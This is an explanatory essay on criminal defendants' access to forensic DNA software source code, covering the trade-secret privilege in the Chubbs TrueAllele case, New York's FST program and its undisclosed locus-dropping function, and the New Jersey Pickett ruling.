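Chubbs's lawyer, Angelyn Gates, asked for the source code in November 2013 and later argued that the DNA was the only evidence against him. The prosecutors replied that disclosure would be "financially devastating" for Cybergenetics. The company offered to run a limited set of the defence's own data through TrueAllele and to show defence experts how the program worked. It would not provide a working copy, which cost $60,000. The offer would have given the defence real access to evidence, since test runs can reveal faults that no one would find by reading code, but the company would have controlled the tests.

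The trial judge, Richard Romero, ordered Perlin to produce the code, and a Pennsylvania court told Perlin to comply. When Perlin failed to appear, Romero issued a warrant for him but held it back. In July 2014, Romero ruled that Chubbs needed the code to exercise his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. He thought a protective order would be enough to safeguard Perlin's interests.

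On 26 August, Perlin came to court with an encrypted copy of the code. Romero was willing to grant the protective order, but he warned that the trial would reveal some of the code. The prosecutors then refused to hand it over, and Romero excluded the TrueAllele results.

### What Chubbs had to show

Section 1060 of California's Evidence Code gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege, claimed personally or through an agent or employee, to refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". In criminal cases, two further sections allow a judge to restrict the secret to the lawyers, vet the defence's expert and close the courtroom while witnesses discuss the code. The judge must normally reject an expert who competes with the owner.

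Chubbs argued that in criminal cases these protections replaced the power to refuse. An owner could ask for a protective order but could not withhold the secret altogether. The appeal judges thought it made no sense to force an owner to disclose a secret, even under protection, to a defendant who had not shown that he needed it. They adopted a test from a 1992 civil case against the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone:

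1. The owner shows that the information is a trade secret.
2. The person who wants it makes a "prima facie, particularized showing" that it is relevant and necessary to his case.
3. The owner shows what would be wrong with a protective order.

Chubbs failed at the second step, so Perlin never had to explain why a protective order would be inadequate. The defence expert, Allan Jamieson, had written that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to assess the TrueAllele result, but he had not explained how he would use it. Perlin had written that the program ran to about 170,000 lines, that reading them would reveal nothing meaningful, and that he already disclosed the underlying mathematical model. The judges counted Gates's grasp of the method against her, reasoning that if she understood TrueAllele so well, she could manage without the code. They also held that the right to confront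 witnesses applies at trial and does not entitle a defendant to privileged material beforehand.

A person who has never seen a program's code cannot say which line is wrong, but can still describe a plan for examining it, such as checking whether it carries out the published model. Jamieson had not described one. The defence later submitted a declaration from another expert, Travis Doom, about the need for the code, but the appeal judges declined to consider it because Romero had never seen it. A better-prepared defence might therefore have passed the test. Preparation is much less help against an undisclosed change of method, like the one in New York City's DNA software, because the published description does not show where to look and the defendant needs the code itself to find a reason for requesting it.

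The judges accepted that scientists could establish TrueAllele's reliability without the code, and Perlin had pointed to five validation studies in peer-reviewed journals. Such studies can catch errors that a reader of the code would miss, but their value depends partly on who conducts them. Wexler (2024), in *Testimony of Rebecca Wexler*, told the US Senate that government auditors had found that most studies of such software came from its developers or law enforcement. When she and other researchers at Berkeley tried to buy a licence to study TrueAllele in 2021, the company replied that it did not provide research licences.

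Chubbs pleaded no contest to second-degree murder in March 2016, according to Cybergenetics' *Martell Chubbs pleads no contest to second degree murder* (2016), so no jury weighed the 1.62 quintillion figure. The Long Beach Post's *Felon linked to 1977 murder of teen mother in Long Beach sentenced* reports that he received seven years and eight months under 1977 sentencing rules.

California's rules bar courts and parties from relying on the appeal decision because the judges did not certify it for publication. The law professor Pamela Samuelson writes on the review site Jotwell that it has nonetheless influenced courts in other states. Tashea's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* lists refusals to disclose source code in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington.

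### A privilege with a short history

In her 2018 law review article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that the trade-secret privilege should not exist in criminal cases. She would let judges limit what a defendant's lawyers do with a secret, but not keep it from them. Part of her argument is historical. According to Jotwell's summary of her archival research, courts at first recognized no trade-secret privilege, because they valued the truth more than a witness's secrets. In the early twentieth century, John Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence, supported a privilege for civil suits, and the judge Learned Hand opposed it. A model code of evidence eventually adopted Wigmore's view, but only for civil cases.

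At least twenty-one states have since written a trade-secret privilege into their rules of evidence. California was the first to have one for criminal cases, after it amended its law in 1991, and its legislators wanted to keep secrets from the public, not from defendants. Chubbs was the first decision in which an appeal court used the privilege to block the defence.

The best answer to Wexler's history is the wording of the 1991 law. It sets out what happens when an owner claims the privilege "as provided in Section 1060, during a criminal proceeding", which implies that the privilege applies there. The privilege's short history in criminal cases is also unsurprising, since prosecutors have only recently come to depend on privately owned software. Wexler's history is more useful in states where the privilege is judge-made. Judges there can see from it that they are being asked to extend a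 civil rule and are free to decline, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

### Leaks, and what patent courts do about them

Wexler's second premise is that protective orders are enough to keep secrets safe. But Perlin's fear had some basis. He pointed out that anybody who has a program's source code can easily copy it, and people do sometimes break protective orders. In the 2012 civil case *Bradford Technologies, Inc. v. NCV et al*, a federal court considered serious sanctions after someone violated an order covering source code, and allowed an investigation into whether the plaintiff had misused the code.

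Wexler replies that the owner of a leaked secret can sue, and that a lawyer who leaks one risks professional discipline and prosecution for contempt of court. Companies that share secrets in ordinary business negotiations usually have only a confidentiality agreement to protect them.

Patent litigation is a harder test of such orders because the two sides are often competitors. A company that suspects a rival of copying its invention will ask to see the rival's source code. Michaels (2023), in *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty*, shows that judges generally order disclosure when the code is relevant and necessary. In the smartphone dispute between Apple and Samsung, the court acknowledged that engineers and managers "howl" at having to show their code to a fierce competitor, but held that they must. Commonly, the other side's experts read the code on a standalone computer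 while the owner watches. Royka and Zuziak (2025), in *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation*, report that the federal appeals court for patents recently refused to overturn a disclosure order against the chip maker Micron.

Michaels finds it perverse that criminal defendants get less access to code than patent litigants. A prisoner is unlikely to start a rival software company, and he has his liberty at stake rather than a patent lawsuit. Michaels suspects money explains the difference, since companies in patent cases can pay many lawyers and experts to negotiate the terms and read the code. He would put the burden on software companies to disclose enough for defendants to challenge their products.

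In *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law on Motion to Compel*, Washington state judge Spearman described a difference that might justify treating patent and criminal cases differently. In a patent dispute, an expert first identifies the function that matters and a programmer then concentrates on it, while a criminal defendant looking for an unknown error may have to search the whole program. This is a fair point about the search's cost and chance of success, but it has little to do with leaks, because an expert hired by a defendant is no more likely to pass on what he reads than one hired by a competitor.

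Michaels also makes a weaker argument, that AI tools are hard to recreate even for someone who has examined their technical details. This does not apply to conventional code like TrueAllele's, and anyone who obtains a trained model's numerical weights can run an exact copy of it. His comparison with patent cases does not depend on this argument, since courts in those cases order disclosure even of code that is easy to copy.

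The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Protective orders governing discovery in federal criminal cases* credits protective orders with speeding up disclosure, but says judges should reserve them for suitable cases because they can burden the defence. Such orders also keep an expert from warning other defendants, as with Rudin's review of COMPAS, so Wexler's remedy is better suited to correcting individual cases than to correcting the system.

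### Would anyone still write the software?

Wexler also argues that the privilege protects companies more than trade-secret law itself does. That law lets an owner sue people who steal a secret or break a duty to keep it, but gives him no right to keep the secret from everybody. The privilege allows him to withhold it even from a defendant who has no plans to compete and would be under a court order not to misuse it. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, see the same pattern well beyond the criminal courts, with companies using trade-secret claims for open-ended concealment.

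Developers answer that nobody would invest without secrecy. Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over twenty years on TrueAllele. In 2012 a Pennsylvania court accepted that the company could not sell the program if people could get it for free. Secrecy has also become more important to software companies since 2014, when the U.S. Supreme Court made software harder to patent.

Ram (2018), in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, replies that secrecy is only one way to encourage new technology. Governments can fund research with grants, reward finished products with prizes, give a company exclusive rights for a period, or reduce its taxes. They are unusually well placed to do this because they are the main buyers of forensic software. They can also require companies to publish their code in return for the money. Published code, unlike code under a protective order, is open to every defendant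 and researcher.

Ram illustrates the harm of secrecy with the case of Billy Ray Johnson, whom a California court sentenced to life without parole in 2015 for a series of burglaries and sexual assaults that he says he did not commit. TrueAllele linked him to three crime scenes. His lawyer offered to sign a protective order, but Perlin refused to show the code to the defence expert, and the judge admitted the results anyway. The case shows that the privilege can deny a defendant any access to the code, but it does not show that the program's results were wrong.

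Wexler's proposals would require public money and legislation, and her claim that developers would respond well to other incentives is a prediction. Cybergenetics' history provides a small test of whether disclosure ruins a developer. According to a passage from Wexler's article reprinted by Boing Boing (2018), the company began offering defence experts limited access to the code under protective orders after she posted a draft in February 2017. In the Chubbs case, Perlin had counted about 200 criminal cases in which courts had seen TrueAllele evidence. In its 2022 slides, the company claims 10,000 criminal cases for crime laboratories. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and the company set the terms of access, but limited disclosure evidently did not put it out of business.

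Siems, Strandburg and Vincent go further than Ram. They argue that shielding information from court-ordered disclosure is unlikely to serve even the goals of trade-secret law, so judges have no basis for assuming that this secrecy benefits society enough to outweigh the risk of injustice.

### Subpoenas and fishing expeditions

The last premise is that the privilege harms defendants. Wexler expects companies to claim it too often and judges to exclude important evidence as a result. She also argues that the same test is harder to pass in a criminal case than in a civil one. Parties to a civil suit, such as the New York parole applicants, can use the other documents they obtain to show why they need the secret. Chubbs faced a test designed for civil suits but had much weaker tools for gathering the evidence to meet it.

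Defendants who are refused the code can sometimes win by other means. Wexler describes a man in Pennsylvania who faced the death penalty and could not examine the program behind the key evidence against him. The jury acquitted him on all counts. His case does not help a defendant whose best argument depends on what is in the code.

Prosecutors and companies reasonably worry that if every defendant could demand a company's most valuable secret, some would do so only to make the prosecution too expensive. Wexler answers that criminal procedure already limits what defendants can demand and that judges can refuse abusive requests. The appeal judges in Chubbs cited one such limit, which requires a defendant who subpoenas a third party's records to give specific facts that justify the request.

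Even without a privilege, a judge could still decide that a defendant who has not seen the code has no specific facts. Abolishing the privilege would help Chubbs only if judges accepted a good explanation of why the code is relevant and stopped requiring proof that he needs it. Wexler's proposal to the Senate would use this lower standard by requiring disclosure of all relevant trade-secret evidence under a reasonable protective order.

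### Secret police methods

Police and prosecutors have a privilege of their own for investigative methods that would stop working if criminals knew about them. Judges have cited it in more than 1,100 federal opinions over forty years. In *Law Enforcement Privilege*, Wexler (2025) accepts that the privilege has a serious purpose and proposes to limit it rather than abolish it.

Her main example is the Stingray, a device that tricks nearby mobile phones into giving up information. Police concealed their use of Stingrays from courts for more than a decade, and some officers lied about them in hearings. Contracts with the manufacturer required police to withhold details even if a court ordered disclosure, and prosecutors dropped some cases rather than disclose them. The secrecy ended because a defendant representing himself spent years in prison researching the device. He found what the courts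 had missed, although he exposed concealment by the police and not a fault in the device.

Wexler thinks judges have been using the reason for the privilege as the test for applying it. They consider whether the police would lose something if the method became generally known, which is true of almost any secret method. She wants them to consider instead how much disclosure in this case would add to the risk of a leak. A judge would start by finding out what conditions the police had placed on access to the information, which can usually be discussed in open court without revealing the method. If the police had been careless with the information, the judge would have grounds to doubt the claim of privilege. If they had been careful, the judge would compare their precautions with those the court could impose, and would normally order disclosure if a protective order could match or exceed them.

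Suppose a police department had given a device's manual to hundreds of officers without special restrictions. Letting one defence lawyer read it under a court order would add little risk, however damaging publication might be. The risks are harder to compare when the reader has a motive to share the manual that the officers lack, as a defendant might if his friends were still committing the same crime. A judge can reduce that risk by letting only the lawyer and an expert read it. If courts used this comparison as a test, police could respond by imposing stricter conditions on paper, so the test would work only if judges checked whether anyone had followed them.

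### Bills in Congress

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would do much of what Wexler wants. Representatives Mark Takano of California and Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania reintroduced it in April 2021, promising defendants access to source code (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, *Reps. Takano and Evans Reintroduce the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act*, 2021). The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), which they introduced that February, would stop anyone from using a trade-secret privilege to deny the defence evidence in criminal proceedings. It would also create federal standards and a testing programme for forensic software, which could find a fault before any defendant had to prove that he needed the code.

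The Hill's *How AI risks creating a 'black box' at the heart* reports that Takano's bills never gained enough support to pass. The 2024 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Takano does not appear to have introduced another by late 2026. Section 1060 is still in the California Evidence Code's *Particular Privileges* (2026), and Wexler's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) still argues for abolition.

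A federal rule of evidence would not have helped Chubbs, because California prosecuted him in state court, where the state's own trade-secret privilege applied. Wexler's Senate testimony also proposes that Congress let police agencies spend federal grants on AI systems only if the sellers allow independent researchers to test them, a condition that could affect state cases.

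## New York's DNA software: an undisclosed function found by the defence

The appeal judges in the Chubbs case wanted a defendant to explain why he needed a program's source code before a court would order its release. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's crime laboratory to disclose the source code of its DNA software to a defendant who could not have known what it contained. The first outside expert to read the code found a function that discarded part of the DNA evidence. The laboratory had added this function in 2011, after the state approved the program, and used the program in about 1,350 cases.

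### From a swab to a ratio

Forensic laboratories read only part of a person's genome. In *People v. Thompson* (2019), the Manhattan trial judge Mark Dwyer explains that the city's analysts looked at 15 locations where a short DNA pattern repeats. The number of repeats differs between people, and each variant, such as 11 or 17 repeats, is called an allele. Everybody inherits one allele from each parent at every location, so a clean sample from one person shows up to 30 alleles.

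Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspect has variants 11 and 17 at one location and that a clean sample shows exactly those two. If the DNA is his, the probability of seeing them is 1. If 10% of the variants in the population are 11s and 20% are 17s, the probability that a stranger would have this pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. The likelihood ratio for the location is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25. The ratio for the whole sample is the product of the ratios for all the locations, assuming that they vary independently:

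likelihood ratio = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₁₅

Fifteen locations with a ratio of 25 each would give more than 900 quintillion, which is how DNA evidence reaches such enormous figures.

Mixtures are much harder to interpret. A gun that three people have handled may carry up to 90 variants, and nothing shows which ones belong to the same person. In small or old samples, some of a person's variants may fail to appear (drop-out), and contamination may add stray ones (drop-in). A missing variant therefore does not rule out a suspect. Analysts used to report that such a suspect "could not be excluded", but in 2009 scientific bodies began to insist on numbers.

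Probabilistic genotyping software produces these numbers. It works through the combinations of variants that the contributors might have had, and weights each one by how common its variants are and how often drop-out and drop-in occur. It does this twice, first assuming that the suspect contributed and then assuming that an unknown person did instead. A ratio above 1 supports the first assumption, and one below 1 supports the second.

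The ratio differs from the probability that the suspect left the DNA, which can be low even when the ratio is large. Suppose that 1,000 people, including the suspect, were equally likely to have left the DNA on a gun. A ratio of 156 raises the odds that it was the suspect from 1:999 to 156:999, a probability of about 13.5%.

### Approval and a hurried repair

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the crime laboratory, began developing the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2009. Much of its history comes from sworn testimony that the Brooklyn judge Chun (2023) summarized in *People v Burrus*. Two laboratory scientists, Theresa Caragine and Adele Mitchell, led the project, and a contractor did most of the programming. To estimate drop-out and drop-in, the staff tested more than 2,000 samples from known donors and counted how often each occurred.

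They then validated the program on mixtures whose contributors they knew. They compared the mixtures with more than 1,200 people who had not contributed, making over half a million comparisons. In 163 of these, or 0.03%, the ratio wrongly came out above 1. A panel of scientists, the state's DNA Subcommittee, heard four presentations and recommended approval in October 2010. The state's Commission on Forensic Science agreed in December. The panel voted unanimously, although its members had not had access to the source code, as ProPublica reported.

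The laboratory started using FST on cases on 7 April 2011. The next day, the program produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because no probability is below zero. Mitchell told everyone to stop using it. A programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a couple of words from a line of code, so FST applied the wrong drop-out rates to some amounts of DNA. The staff restored the earlier code, and Mitchell added a new rule, called the 0.97 cap, to prevent negative ratios.

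FST was back in use by June or July; accounts differ. The laboratory first ran what it called a performance check, testing the altered program against 1,246 non-contributors and rerunning some of the validation samples. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the comparison of results before and after the change covered only twelve samples, and that the new rule affected just two of them.

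The laboratory did not report the change to the commission. Eugene Lien, an assistant director, said in a 2017 affidavit that it did not need to, because the change "did not affect the methodology of the program". But Craig O'Connor, also an assistant director, testified in 2022 that the changes met a professional guideline's definition of a material modification, one that "may have a consequential effect on analytical results". He still thought the performance check was enough.

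Outside auditors also missed the change. Fourteen of them spent four days at the laboratory in 2012, and their organization then wrote that there had been no software upgrades since its last audit in 2010. O'Connor explained that auditors review protocols and case files but do not run the software.

### How the function worked

The new rule dealt with variant frequencies that added up to more than 1. At any location, the frequencies of all the variants in a population should add up to 1. A mixture from three people may contain nearly all the common variants, and drop-in can add more. Laboratories also assign very rare variants a minimum frequency, which can push the total above 1 and give FST an impossible figure to use.

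The function, called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, avoided this by discarding the location:

1. It listed every variant that had appeared at a location in any of the test runs on the evidence.
2. It added up the frequencies of those variants in each of four reference populations: Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic.
3. If the total was 0.97 or more in any one population, it marked the location for removal.
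4. After checking every location, it deleted the marked ones from the evidence, from the suspect's profile and from the profiles of any known contributors.

FST then calculated the ratio from the remaining locations. Suppose a sample shows five variants whose frequencies in the Asian population are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.10. These total 0.98, so FST removes the location from the calculations for all four populations, even if the total in the other three is only 0.90. Deleting a location has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1.

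This could harm a defendant. In an invented example, the ratios for fourteen locations multiply to 40, and the ratio for the fifteenth is 0.02 because the variants there fit the defendant badly. With every location included, the result is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8, which slightly favours the view that he did not contribute. If FST drops the fifteenth location, the result is 40, and the laboratory tells the jury that there is "moderate" support for the view that he contributed. The error can also help a defendant. If the fifteenth ratio were 5, dropping it would reduce the result from 200, which the laboratory called "strong" support, to 40.

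The function may not have been necessary. John Buckleton, a New Zealand forensic scientist who testified for the prosecution in the Burrus case, did not think the frequencies had caused the negative ratio. He believed the other changes had fixed it.

### Five years of refusals

Defence lawyers asked for FST's code for more than five years. The laboratory refused, saying the program was proprietary, even when the lawyers offered to accept a protective order. The laboratory was a public body, though it also tested samples for about fifty other jurisdictions.

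Some defendants made progress without the code. In 2012 the laboratory settled a dispute in a Brooklyn case by handing over its validation data on paper, which the defence team scanned and partly transcribed. After a long admissibility hearing, Dwyer became the first judge to exclude FST results, in *People v Collins* (2015). He found that scientists disagreed about several of its methods, such as estimating drop-out from the total amount of DNA and validating the program on clean laboratory samples. The laboratory had also chosen only three people to represent Asia when it calculated its probabilities. But outsiders still did not know about the 0.97 cap, and nearly every other judge continued to admit the results.

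The breakthrough came in the federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in his ex-girlfriend's Bronx flat, where he sometimes stayed. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni held that the source code was relevant, at least to an admissibility hearing, and issued a protective order (ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*).

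Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensic consulting firm in Ohio, read the code for the defence and found the function. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* calls his review the first of FST's code. Adams wrote that the correctness of the program's behaviour "should be seriously questioned", but the laboratory dismissed his criticisms as stylistic. Johnson pleaded guilty, and in August 2017 Caproni sentenced him to 28 months, most of which he had already served.

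Under the protective order, Adams could not discuss the code with lawyers in other cases, and the public versions of his affidavits were heavily redacted. ProPublica filed a public records request for the code in July 2017, but the laboratory refused, citing the security of its computer systems. In September the reporters asked Caproni to lift her order, and this time the laboratory did not object. She lifted it in October, and ProPublica published the code online (*Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*). Any defendant with an FST result could now have an expert look for the function's effects.

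Adams could find the function by reading the code because FST is a conventional program. The rule has its own block of code, with a comment above it describing what it does. A trained model has no such block, so disclosing its numerical weights would not expose a change of method in the same way. But developers can alter a trained model after its approval just as easily, and an evaluation of the earlier version would be just as misleading.

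### Testing the effect

The published code allowed outsiders to measure what the function did. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) ran FST with the function on and off. Turning it off was meant to imitate the program that the state had approved, whose code the laboratory has never released. They tested the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study and found that the function removed at least one location from 104 of them (23.7%).

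They first compared the mixtures with people who had contributed to them. In 36 of 1,245 comparisons (2.9%), the function changed the result enough to alter the verbal label, for example from "strong" to "moderate". It lowered the ratio below 1 for three contributors whom the program had correctly linked to a mixture, and raised it above 1 for one whom the program had missed.

To test the effect on innocent people, the researchers compared forty of the affected mixtures with the DNA of 700 people who had not contributed to them. Across these 28,000 comparisons, turning the function on created five false inclusions, meaning that the likelihood ratio rose above 1 for someone whose DNA was not in the mixture. It also removed four false inclusions according to the paper's text, or five according to its table.

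In the table, there were 23 false inclusions with or without the function. But the function made some of them look more convincing. Nine were labelled "moderate" or stronger with it on, compared with five with it off.

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards including innocent people. They base this on plots of the individual ratios, but the changes in labels are more mixed. Of the non-contributors whose label changed, roughly 70 moved towards exclusion and 40 towards inclusion, and the program excluded most of them either way. The evidence that the function altered results is much stronger than the evidence that it systematically favoured the prosecution. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that anyone had intended to harm defendants, and they blame a sloppy fix and a failure to consider whom it might affect.

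Buckleton and some of his colleagues tested the function on a near copy of FST. Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020), in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, simulated mixtures of three people and found that removing a location with six variants helped the suspect on average, while removing one with five worked against him. Removal usually helped suspects with rare variants, since a rare variant found in the sample is strong evidence against the person who has it. It often hurt suspects with common variants, because the discarded location had counted in their favour.

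Buckleton had a professional interest in FST as a creator of STRmix, the commercial program that replaced it in New York. He was also troubled by what he saw as misstatements about FST by people working for the defence. He and the statistician James Curran responded in a separate note, *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (2020), which describes the 0.97 rule much as Matthews and colleagues do. The two sides agree on how the function worked and disagree mainly on how much it mattered. Buckleton testified that it had helped the prosecution and the defence about equally. Even if he is right about defendants overall, the function could still have harmed individual defendants by discarding evidence in their favour.

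None of these tests shows how many real cases the function changed. If it affected casework as often as it affected the validation mixtures, it would have removed evidence in around 320 of the 1,350 cases, but the ratio would have crossed 1 in very few of them. The laboratory's analysts compared each suspect with the mixture by eye before running FST and did not run it if they had excluded him, which would have prevented some false inclusions. But real crime samples are often in worse condition than those prepared in a laboratory.

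### Why no defendant noticed

An FST report listed the inputs and a ratio for each of the four reference populations, and the laboratory reported the lowest ratio. The report did not show that the program had removed a location. A defendant could confirm that his profile and the variants from the evidence were correct without learning that the program had ignored some of them. Comparing his result with another defendant's would not have helped, because their samples and profiles would differ in many other ways.

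The published description of FST did not mention the function either. Buckleton testified that he understood from a conversation with Mitchell that it had dropped out of the paper during editing. He found this plausible and did not think anyone had hidden the function, since it was clearly visible in the code. But the laboratory kept the code secret, so this was of no use to a defendant. The validation study was no safeguard, because the laboratory had completed it before changing the program.

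A working copy of the program might have been enough to reveal the problem. An expert could have altered the suspect's variants at one location and noticed that the ratio did not change. Buckleton argues that testing generally finds more errors than reading code, but the laboratory refused to provide either the program or its code.

FST's fault was an undisclosed change of method rather than a misaligned objective. The number of people affected made no difference to the chance of detecting it. Hundreds of defendants received FST results without discovering the function, which one expert then found by reading the code.

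### Past convictions

In September 2017, a group of defence lawyers asked the state's inspector general to investigate the laboratory and the thousands of cases in which it had used FST or a disputed technique for testing very small samples. The complaint ended up with the DNA Subcommittee, which had approved both methods. In December it replied that there had been no significant malfunction. According to O'Connor, the subcommittee did not decide whether the 0.97 cap was a material change. Ranajit Chakraborty, a former member who had voted for FST in 2010, later said he would have voted against it if he had known what he had since learned.

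When Dwyer again excluded FST results in 2017, most New York judges who had considered the question disagreed with him, and in 2019 he described his earlier ruling as "essentially a dead letter". The state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, revived the issue in March 2020. It ruled in *People v Williams* that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without an admissibility hearing. *The New York Court of Appeals Returns* (2022) points out that the ruling did not declare the results inadmissible.

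The consequences for a convicted person depended on the other evidence. Appeal courts ordered new trials in *People v Pelt* (New York Appellate Division, 2020) and *People v Adeyeye*, noting in *Adeyeye* that the proof without FST was not overwhelming. In *People v Patterson* (2022), prosecutors argued that defence lawyers now had access to the program and used it themselves. The court said this did not show a scientific consensus and ordered a hearing. But the conviction stood in *People v Foster-Bey* (New York Court of Appeals, 2020), where the defendant admitted shooting a police officer, though he called it an accident.

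A New Jersey court went further in 2022. Daniel Rochat was serving life for murder, and the prosecution had used FST to link the victim's DNA to a sink in a flat to which he had access. In *State v. Rochat*, Geiger (2022) held that neither FST nor the laboratory's technique for very small samples was generally accepted by scientists, and ordered a new trial. Mayer Herskovic was sentenced to four years for a gang assault in Brooklyn after the laboratory linked him to DNA on the victim's shoe, but his conviction was overturned in 2018. Queens Daily Eagle's *Conviction Overturned in Hasidic Gang Attack on Gay Black Man* (2018) reports that he was already free on bail. His lawyer had planned to argue that FST had never been tested on a community as closely related as Herskovic's.

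The New York rulings after Williams were based on the lack of hearings, not on proof that the function had changed anyone's result. The laboratory does not appear to have rerun its old cases with the function off, and no prisoner appears to have been freed because of such a test. An expert can now check a case without rerunning it. For example, Buckleton examined the data for James Burrus, whom prosecutors charged with a 1980 murder, and found that the function had not been triggered.

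The laboratory reanalysed some pending cases with STRmix. FST had given a ratio of 52.4 million for Johnnie Jackson, on the assumption that three people's DNA was on a gun. STRmix indicated four people, too many for the laboratory to calculate a ratio. For David Seepersad, the estimated number of people rose from two to three, and the new ratio was far more incriminating than FST's 172 million. These results show how much an analyst's assumptions can matter, but they do not isolate the effect of the 0.97 cap.

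The laboratory switched to STRmix for new samples in January 2017. It attributes the change to new FBI requirements, not to any fault in FST. In 2022 O'Connor testified that the laboratory would still use FST when a case required comparison with a sample processed under the old system.

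## TrueAllele: when courts order the code to be opened, and when they do not

After the discovery in New York, defendants who wanted the source code of TrueAllele, the commercial DNA program in the Chubbs case, could now argue that a similar program had done something its published description left out. In February 2021 a New Jersey appeal court accepted this argument and ordered prosecutors to produce the code. In March 2026 the federal appeal court for a region that includes New Jersey upheld TrueAllele evidence against a man whose lawyers never got the code in his case. It did so partly because the lawyers had been free to test a running copy of the program.

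### An offer to inspect by hand

The New Jersey case, *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021), began on the night of 16 April 2017, when two police officers saw two men fire into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and police found two handguns and a ski mask along the routes the men had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis showed that Pickett was the main contributor to two samples from the mask, but the samples from the guns were not good enough for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask but did not link Ferrara to anything.

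New Jersey's courts had not yet ruled on TrueAllele, so the trial judge held an admissibility hearing. Mark Perlin, the program's creator, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, the design and testing records, and the bug reports.

Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code, but only on an isolated computer, at a time and place of the company's choosing, with a company representative watching and a camera recording. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would have to surrender them afterwards. For any breach, the expert would automatically owe $1,000,000. The prosecutors also wanted the defence to carry $3,000,000 in liability insurance, and they wanted the penalty to cover negligent mishandling as well as deliberate leaks.

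Pickett's expert was Nathaniel Adams, who had found the hidden function in New York's software. He objected that he could not run the code, and that a ban on email would keep him from consulting the biologists and statisticians he needed. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability. The defence proposed its own order. The code would stay on a computer supplied by Cybergenetics, and nobody with a commercial interest in a competing product could see it. The expert could use software tools and copy the relevant lines into a sealed report. Anyone who wilfully broke the order would face civil and criminal sanctions.

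The prosecutors dropped the demands for the expert's notes and for inspection fees, and offered a room in their office for the inspection. The court put off oral argument at least seven times while the two sides negotiated. In June 2020 the trial judge denied the defence's request, noting that its expert was welcome to visit the prosecutor's office, look at the code and take notes.

### What Pickett had to show

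Three appeal judges overruled him. They held that when prosecutors rely on new probabilistic genotyping software, the defendant may examine its source code and development records for the admissibility hearing, under a protective order, if he shows a "particularized need". A trial judge should consider four factors:

1. whether there is a rational basis for disclosure, including support from an expert;
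2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can safeguard the company's intellectual property;
4. anything else that is particular to the case.

Chubbs had failed a similar-sounding test because his expert never explained what he would do with the code, whereas Adams submitted twenty-four pages on what he wanted to examine and why. The same New Jersey court had recently set aside an order to disclose the algorithms in a bullet-imaging device because nothing concrete in the record supported it. The test therefore favours defendants who can find and pay for an expert like Adams. Pickett had support from the state's public defender, and several national organizations filed briefs on his side.

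The judges based the terms of inspection on practice in patent litigation. A model order used by the federal court in Northern California, which hears some of the world's most valuable patent cases, sets no financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. The judges found no order with terms as rigid as those Cybergenetics wanted.

The fourth factor concerned likelihood ratios. Unlike a breath test, which a laboratory can check against a blood sample, a program's likelihood ratio has no true value to be checked against. The judges reasoned that the next best check is whether the code carries out the method that scientists have approved. A 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had recommended that independent groups investigate this, but nobody had done so for TrueAllele.

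Prosecutors pointed to thirty-six validation studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of the seven and had advised on the other. Upturn, an organization that works on technology and justice, added that every study the prosecutors cited was older than the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples. Those studies could not reveal faults introduced later, and New York's laboratory had made its undisclosed change after validation.

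Eighteen courts had already refused to open TrueAllele's code, but the New Jersey judges called this line of cases a "house of cards" because many of the rulings relied on *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a 2012 Pennsylvania decision. The *Foley* court had accepted Perlin's assertion that validation studies are the best test of source code, and it cited two studies without mentioning his part in both. The New Jersey judges were right that repeating a ruling adds no scientific evidence, though some of the later courts had heard expert testimony themselves.

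They were less careful with the evidence on their own side, writing that New York's program overestimated the likelihood of guilt when the published tests show errors in both directions. The makers of a rival program, STRmix (2021), complained that the ruling and the briefs behind it contained false statements about their software. Schwartz, a deputy to the state's attorney general, argued in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* that reading code "has never uncovered any errors" in this kind of software and that people had found them all by testing it. That is half true of New York's program. The impossible negative ratio appeared when the laboratory ran the program, but Adams found the rule the laboratory had added in response by reading the code.

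### After the ruling

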